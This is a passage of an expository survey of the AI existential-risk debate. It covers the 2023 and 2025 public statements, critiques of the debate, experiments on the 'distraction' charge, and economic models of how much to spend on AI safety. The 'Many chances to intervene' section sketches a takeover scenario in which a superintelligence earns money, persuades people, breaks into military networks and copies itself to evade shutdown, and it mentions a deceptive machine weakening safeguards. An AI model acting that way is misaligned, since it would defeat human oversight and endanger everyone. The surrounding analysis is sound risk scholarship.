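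As with errors in calculated risks, the unreliability of these estimates doesn't make the risk small, so doubt about a figure of 10% is no reason to replace it with zero. Huang's 0% is the hardest figure to defend because it requires certainty about machines that nobody has built.

How precise the estimates must be depends on the decision. A cost-benefit analysis that favours a policy at 10% and rejects it at 0.1% can't rely on them, because informed people who have heard each other's arguments differ by more than that. But showing that the risk is not negligible requires only a lower limit. Most of the sceptics who have given a figure put the risk well above one in a million, including the superforecasters at 0.38% and the sceptics in the institute's project at 0.12%. Thorstad's one in 5 million is a rare exception. Even those low figures could be far too high if the overstatement in the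 "1 in X" experiment reflects a general habit. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

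## The public statements of 2023 and the critics of the debate, 2021 to 2026

In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed public warnings that AI might end humanity, and many people heard the idea for the first time. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released the previous November, had already put AI in the news every day. Earlier sceptics had mostly argued about how likely the danger was, but many of the critics who came with this wider audience asked whose values the debate reflects, who benefits from it and what it leads people to neglect.

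### Three statements without a probability

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference eight years earlier, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take every job and perhaps take control of civilisation. They gave no probabilities for these outcomes, but argued that people should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

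On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter.

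The sentence was easy to sign partly because "priority" is vague. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected loss is 8 million lives, slightly more than the roughly 7 million deaths countries officially reported from Covid-19. Someone with a sceptic's estimate could therefore sign it while counting only people now alive. Someone who put the risk at 50% could sign it too, so readers can infer very little about a signatory's p(doom) from the signature.

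Pollsters have since asked other people whether they agree with the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Among people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026, 93% agreed before the event and 96% afterwards. Soares co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 15 attendees who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk after an hour and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

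A third statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. It lists human extinction last among its concerns, again without a probability.

The ban proposed in 2025 would require developers to establish safety before building anything, whereas an expected-value calculation requires somebody to estimate the danger before restricting anything. The ban avoids relying on numbers that nobody can check, but lifting it would require a consensus among experts who disagree widely about the risk. If they never agreed, the ban would be permanent, and people would lose whatever good a safe superintelligence would have done.

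Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, defends an unequal burden of proof in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this to criminal trials, where the prosecution carries the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He offers the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. That rate comes from about three accidents a year across about 100,000 flights a day.

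At that limit the expected loss would still be 800 lives, so few people would call the limit too cautious. But nobody knows how to show that a new kind of machine is that safe. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. His principle is convincing as a reason to investigate a danger before dismissing it. If people also use it to decide what may be built, wrongly forbidding a useful technology would do harm too, so the burden of proof is less one-sided.

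### Whose values and whose emergency

The most thorough early criticism came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer of the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk depends on a narrow set of values. They called its dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three views that few people hold together: transhumanism (the hope that people will use technology to surpass their biological limits), a utilitarian ethics that adds up welfare across everyone who could ever live, and strong longtermism.

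Cremer and Kemp called the study of global catastrophes vital, but they wanted researchers to separate how a catastrophe might happen from how bad extinction would be. They also recommended borrowing from disaster research, which studies how exposed and vulnerable a society is as well as the hazard itself. An earthquake kills far more people in a city of weak buildings, and an AI accident may likewise kill far more in a society that relies on a single system to run its power grid. Finally, they wanted the public to have more say in the policies that researchers recommend.

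Their criticism applies to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which a comfortable society that never developed advanced technology would count as a disaster, and to calculations with 10⁵² future lives. It is much weaker against the ordinary-stakes argument, because a person needs no unusual philosophy to think that the death of 8 billion people would be terrible. This reply does not answer their point about the public having a say, because a majority of voters may want governments to reduce the danger without wanting a small and unrepresentative group of researchers to choose how.

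Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their acronym covers transhumanism, longtermism, effective altruism and four related movements. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same ideas inspire both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the warnings that it could kill everyone. This, they say, is why some people who warn of extinction also run or fund AI companies.

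A belief can be true even if it has disreputable origins. Turing and Wiener worried about controlling machines decades before anyone founded most of these movements, and Wiener's worry about badly chosen scores doesn't depend on any hope of a transhuman future. But Gebru and Torres do help explain why so many people who fear superintelligence have tried to build it first. They also want engineers to build systems for specific, well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. People worried about extinction could support that proposal too.

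Others object that the people in the debate are thinking mainly of themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions the decision to call extinction the most important risk, though it does not dismiss existential risk entirely. It argues that this framing comes from wealthy groups in the global North, who try to minimise future suffering while ignoring suffering already happening elsewhere. A person who counts every life equally would at least have to compare the expected losses before answering this objection.

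Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, in *Existential Security* (2023), examine what happens when people treat humanity's survival as a matter of security. Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that normally unacceptable measures seem justified. With all of humanity supposedly at stake, almost any measure might seem justified. Bostrom's 2002 case for preemptive force is an example.

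A defender can answer that war and repression do harm too, and an honest calculation would include that harm. This is correct but not very reassuring, because the officials who declare an emergency usually do the calculation, and estimates of AI risk are imprecise enough to support almost any answer. Supporters of strong measures have a better reply if the measures have time limits, can be reviewed by courts, and don't depend on one agency's secret estimate.

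### The claim that distant danger distracts

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar case that July in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws, and researchers and the public can pay attention to only so many dangers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the critics of the debate include people in the industry as well as its opponents.

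Richards and colleagues accept that research on existential risk should continue, but they deny that extinction by a rogue superintelligence should be a global priority on the level of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also give examples of how efforts to reduce extinction risk can conflict with efforts to reduce other harms from AI. A government worried about uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models, but open release can help outsiders inspect them and can prevent monopolies. Researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about extinction may spend less time checking whether their models amplify social biases.

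Critics compare the argument from small probabilities with Pascal's wager. This is a good objection to Jonathan Schell's version, which assumes infinite stakes, but it doesn't apply to the version with finite stakes, where a low enough probability makes the loss unimportant. The critics also ask why anyone who finds the danger plausible does not want to bomb data centres. One answer is that a person who thinks the risk is 1% can support safety tests and inspections without supporting an attack that might start a war.

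Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction often also make a claim about motives. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that such talk diverts attention from the few companies that control most of the world's computing power. He expects governments to misdirect money and attention, the largest firms to escape regulation by presenting themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, and the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

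El Louadi dismisses the danger partly because, as of November 2025, nobody had observed a machine improving itself without human direction. That is weak evidence, because people who expect an intelligence explosion think it will start only when machines can do most AI research, and machines could not do that in 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that progress might extend into self-improvement. El Louadi also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used exam for AI systems, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot rise above 100%, so gains must shrink as systems approach the top. His concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on either point.

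In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues try to turn the charge into a testable argument, which they reconstruct as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
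2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than the warnings do. Executives in many industries already had influence, and those in tobacco and energy used it to play down risks. As for laws, the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The researchers also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose.

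This evidence makes the strong form of the charge hard to believe, but it can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Attention to present harms may have grown because of ChatGPT, and might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

### Testing the charge with experiments

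Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction on individuals in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in writing style. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second,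 they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
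| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the existential headlines distracted people, the last three rows should show falls, but only one figure does. People in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, that result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the effect was slightly positive and could easily have been due to chance. The reported figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, a range that includes a small distraction effect but not one as large as in the second experiment.

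Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they were thinking about everyone dying, and resembles the experiment in which people offered almost the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The ratings measure how worried people feel, but probably not how they would weigh one danger against the other.

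The experiments have other limits. Participants gave their ratings after reading five headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. People can also rate two dangers equally high, but a parliamentary committee has to divide limited hearing time between them. Hoes describes the result more cautiously than the article's title does, saying in an account by the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

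*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare grants, hearings and enforcement before and after May 2023, and separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. Some officials have taken the worry about distraction seriously. A House of Lords inquiry concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

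Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for organisations that want stronger AI governance, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, someone who wants laws to prevent extinction may do better to talk about present harms, which is nearly the opposite of what the distraction charge predicts.

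### Many chances to intervene

Some critics expect people to notice the danger and stop it. Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that a superintelligence would understand this and want to preserve humanity, much as people want to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the mines, power plants, factories and shipping. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could reconsider at every major step. They could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

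Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because people could misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints would be of little use after a superintelligence arrives. The machine could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone shut it down. This reply assumes a lot, because a machine could far exceed human thinking in nearly every field, which is how they define superintelligence, and still need thousands of cooperative workers to make a computer chip. However, it might pay those workers, and they might never learn that they were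 working for a machine.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading laboratory joined when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Swoboda and colleagues see little reason to trust companies that would not stop when profits were still modest to do so when far more money is at stake.

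The number of checkpoints also matters less than whether they would fail together. Suppose that there are five, and that each has a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they work independently, the chance that it passes all five is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

Now add a 10% chance that fierce competition or a deceptive machine weakens every checkpoint at once, so that each works only half the time. The chance of passing all five becomes about

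0.1 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 1 in 320

which is roughly 300 times higher. The argument from checkpoints therefore gives good grounds for optimism only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Richards and his colleagues say nothing about this, though their own advice, to defend people against manipulation by today's AI, would help to keep at least one common cause of failure in check.

A related argument is that AI can threaten humanity only through human weaknesses, such as carelessness or greed, so people should work on those. Swoboda and colleagues ask what counts as a weakness. Researchers in different countries might each publish harmless work that becomes dangerous when combined. If that counts as human weakness, so does the cause of every technological accident, and the claim is true but gives no guidance. If it doesn't, some dangers remain even when everyone involved has behaved well.

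### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also argue that governments can't rely on estimates of existential risk, offered an alternative picture of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often conflate: better AI methods, useful products based on those methods, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own obstacles. A system that passes a medical exam is not yet a product that a hospital can use, and a hospital that buys the product still has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the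 work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where errors are dangerous, which would give people time to correct problems.

They also distinguish capability from power. Even a very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people can limit, monitor and cut off that access. They expect companies to do so because unsafe products are bad for business, citing self-driving cars, where firms with poor safety records have fallen behind. They favour resilience, meaning stronger defences against many kinds of accidents and attacks. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a mistake by any of those few could then affect everyone.

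The comparison with electricity is weakest for the AI companies themselves. Hospitals may take twenty years to adopt a new system, but its developers can use it the day they finish it and may have strong reasons to give it broad access to their own computers. Competition can also make companies less safe. A car company whose vehicle kills a pedestrian can lose customers, but there would be no such market penalty after a catastrophe that people do not survive.

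Even someone who finds the picture persuasive should allow for the chance that it is wrong. If she is 95% confident in it, and thinks the risk of extinction would be 10% otherwise, the total is at least

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

or 40 million deaths in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this doesn't tell her what to do. Better defences against cyberattacks help on either picture, whereas a licensing system that leaves three companies in control might make the world more dangerous if AI really is a normal technology. That is a strong reason to start with resilience. It does not settle whether resilience would be enough against a machine that people had lost control of.

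### Catastrophe by accumulation

Critics and defenders have usually pictured existential catastrophe as a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. She adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

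The disruptions she has in mind are mostly familiar, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, discrimination and lost jobs. Each might be survivable alone, but they can make one another worse. If people no longer trust the news, for example, a government may struggle to respond to a cyberattack on its banks, and the resulting losses may reduce trust further. Hinton has said that his worries about extinction differ from Gebru's worries about present harms, which he did not consider existentially serious. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the two worries overlap, and someone who works on disinformation may also be reducing existential risk.

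The idea predates the current dispute. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) likens it to the whimper, one of the four classes of existential risk Bostrom described in 2002, in which evolutionary pressures slowly erode what people value. Bostrom had already warned that choices made soon might determine whether humanity starts down such a path. Kasirzadeh's version differs by ending in a sudden collapse, and it does not require superintelligence.

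Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk with a financial crisis that no single bank causes. Banks gradually reduce their reserves and lend to one another, nothing goes wrong for years, and then one failure spreads through them all. The comparison helps explain how a system can become fragile unnoticed. The hardest thing for her to establish is that the collapse would be permanent, since economies have recovered from every financial crisis so far. Harms like discrimination can be serious reasons for action without being steps towards extinction, and treating them as existential requires evidence that civilisation could not rebuild.

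Vredenburgh also explains why slow risks are difficult to regulate. Some philosophers expect that a bad accident would persuade governments to ban dangerous AI, as accidents have turned people against nuclear power. But if a system absorbs every shock until it reaches a tipping point, such an accident may not happen in time. A regulator who deliberately left safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

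The precautionary principle doesn't solve the problem either. Very roughly, it is the rule that people should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose that "significant" means 1 in 1,000, and that each new AI system adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. No single release reaches the threshold, so a regulator who judges them one at a time approves them all. After 1,000 releases the total risk is about 1%, ten times the threshold. A regulator who judged the whole series at once would have stopped it, but the principle doesn't include a rule for choosing between these approaches. The person who accepts a penny for each 1 in 2 million risk of death makes the same mistake of judging each risk separately.

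Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the stress tests that central banks have used since the financial crisis to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A bank passes if it would still have enough capital and cash. Courts, elections and news organisations have no equivalent measure, and she concedes that researchers have yet to work out how to assess their resilience to AI.

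## Small probabilities without the far future, 2022 to 2026

Economists and some longtermists have tried to work out how much a government should spend on safeguards, such as stress tests, to protect people now alive from AI. They use the methods that governments already apply to road safety and air pollution.

### The price of a 1% risk

Cost-benefit analysis requires a price for safety, which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. They look at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs and at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or they ask people directly. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save an average of one life. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies commonly use figures of about $10 million.

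At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

$10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000. The sum excludes everyone who might be born later.

Like Posner's formula for asteroids, this calculation uses the whole risk instead of the reduction that the money buys, so it is not yet a recommendation to spend $100,000. A programme that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth only $10,000 per person. The calculation also takes the price people pay to avoid very small risks and applies it to a much larger one. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk.

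### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to the United States. They start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe on their definition kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so an average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is

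5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%

or about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of measures, such as vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then discount it by 7% a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade, which still leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive.

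Shulman and Thornley think most of these choices understate the package's value. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and the usual government figures for the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the cost.

The reduction itself is the weak point. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That sounds modest, but it is a judgement, and with their cautious prices the package fails if the true figure is below about one in 1,600. The pandemic measures have firmer support. Something as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. AI has no such record. On the other hand, the AI part of the package is cheap.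 On the same cautious prices, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by

0.001 × 10/646 ≈ 1 in 65,000

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government that followed this method would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the far future, because the best measures would already pass the test and further measures would overlap with them and so add less. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Halving either chance lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points. Such diminishing returns are plausible for diseases, but nobody knows how much money would have to be spent on AI risk before returns fell so steeply.

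The method would neglect refuges, because they would save few people now alive. Their purpose is to let a few survivors outlast a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much to give for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

### Growth against extinction

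A government also has to consider what people would lose by avoiding the risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published the following year. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He called his figures for the yearly risk "completely made up" and used them to explore what the best choice depends on.

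Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average American's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is already 12% of consumption, so they should never start.

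How long people would use the AI before stopping depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then use the AI for 40 years, until they consumed 55 times as much as today, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, which is common in economics, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit. If a year of life today scores 6, a year with unlimited consumption scores only 7. People would then use the AI for four and a half years and accept about a 4% chance of extinction.

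The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people for the same growth. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

In a second model, Jones assumes that the whole risk comes at once, when people start using the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

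| Curvature | Growth rises to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one. Jones discounts the future by an effective 1% a year. If people also have a 1% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, a life is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of undiscounted life. If AI halves the chance of dying, a life is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. Someone who wanted only a longer life would therefore accept a risk of up to

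1 − 50/67 ≈ 25%

Counting only people alive today does not necessarily favour caution. An old person who expects AI to cure cancer has a selfish reason to take a gamble that a longtermist would strongly oppose.

But people in the model can only choose between using the AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that they might do better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, an option the model leaves out. A person who would accept a 25% risk for a much longer life should still prefer to wait five years if the risk would then be 5%, unless she is likely to die in the meantime. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

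### A budget for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build the AI despite the risk and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though he admits there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In his model, the danger arrives once, after ten years.

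- If nobody spends anything, the chance of extinction is 1%.
- No amount of money can remove half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending achieved too little.

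These recommendations seem far too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. Yet Jones estimates that removing *all* of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count only one year of payments as a cost, although people pay for ten.

A simpler calculation confirms the problem. Spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. The first dollars spent do a little better than the average, but each still returns only about 40 cents in benefits. With all ten years of payments counted, optimal spending in the model's main case is zero. If the initial risk were 5%, it would be about 8% of GDP a year.

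Jones's conclusion that Americans should spend heavily could still be right, because his assumption about what money can achieve is very pessimistic. Under that assumption, the first $28 billion, a thousandth of GDP, would lower the risk by only about one in 290,000. If some safety work reduces risk at a much lower cost, it is worth buying. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

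### A more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the danger into four steps. Such AI arrives (with probability *p*₁), it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), and its goals are wrong from the start (*p*₃), or they are right at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄). The chance of doom is

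*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each probability is 50%, this comes to about 19%.

They then ask what risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. Suppose growth rises from 1.75% a year to 30% and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, she would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With a utility curvature of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, she would accept only 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table shows this is an error.) If extinction were certain but delayed, she would accept the faster growth only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

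This planner is much more cautious than Jones's, mainly because of how the model measures consumption. Growiec and Prettner express it as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and their results match a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. People that far above subsistence are already close to the ceiling on well-being, so growth can make them almost no better off. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones's figure, based on the values American agencies use, is 6. With Jones's figure, the same planner would accept a risk of about 16%.

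So the very low tolerance depends on valuing life far more highly than governments do. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety, and they ask how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk. That amount, like the $100,000 per person, is an upper limit on what safety is worth, because nobody knows how to eliminate the risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a reason why people may spend too little on preventing extinction. People who expect extinction become more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy what they save. A greater threat therefore gives them less reason to invest in anything that benefits them later, including protection against the threat.

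### What a billion dollars buys

None of these economists has measured how much safety work lowers the risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* leaves such work out, Growiec and Prettner suppose that a payment could eliminate the danger, and the others assume a partial reduction. The table shows how much $1 billion would reduce the risk under their assumptions, along with the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill used in their case for longtermism. The costs per life are based on a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, including 330 million Americans.

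| Whose assumption | Reduction in risk from $1 billion | Cost per life, counting everyone | Cost per life, counting only Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1 in 400,000 | $50,000 | $1.2 million |
| Jones, main case | 1 in 8 million | $1 million | $24 million |

The most optimistic assumption is 80 times the most pessimistic. If a government values a life at $10 million and counts only American lives, the spending is well worth its cost under the first two assumptions but not under the third. If it counts everyone's lives, the spending is well worth its cost under all three. But under each assumption, saving a life this way costs more than saving one with bed nets, which takes about $4,000.

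### Aeroplanes, asteroids and Pascal's mugger

If safety work reduces the risk by only one in 8 million, critics may call it a Pascal's mugging. Gregory Lewis replied in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely take precautions against similarly small risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still train for it and plan for it before take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning would probably cope with an engine failure anyway, so each plan reduces the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million. People still consider pilots who make these plans diligent rather than gullible.

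Airlines operate about 36 million flights a year. A precaution that lowers the risk of a crash on each flight by one in a million prevents about 36 crashes a year, so an airline regulator can be nearly certain that the precaution saves lives. Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can average the results of a precaution against it over millions of attempts.

Asteroid defence, another of Lewis's examples, is closer to the AI case. He puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that someone is watching for one. But watching the sky costs little, so the example supports modest spending on improbable disasters better than it supports giving up a career or a large part of a national budget.

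Lewis also points out that people can make almost any risk look negligible by dividing it up. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury, while doing so every day for a lifetime carries a chance closer to one in five. He suggests giving a risk ordinary treatment if at least one reasonable way of grouping it brings the probability to one in a million. By that test, a large safety programme is not a case of Pascal's mugging, and perhaps neither is each contribution to it, but people will disagree about which groupings are reasonable.

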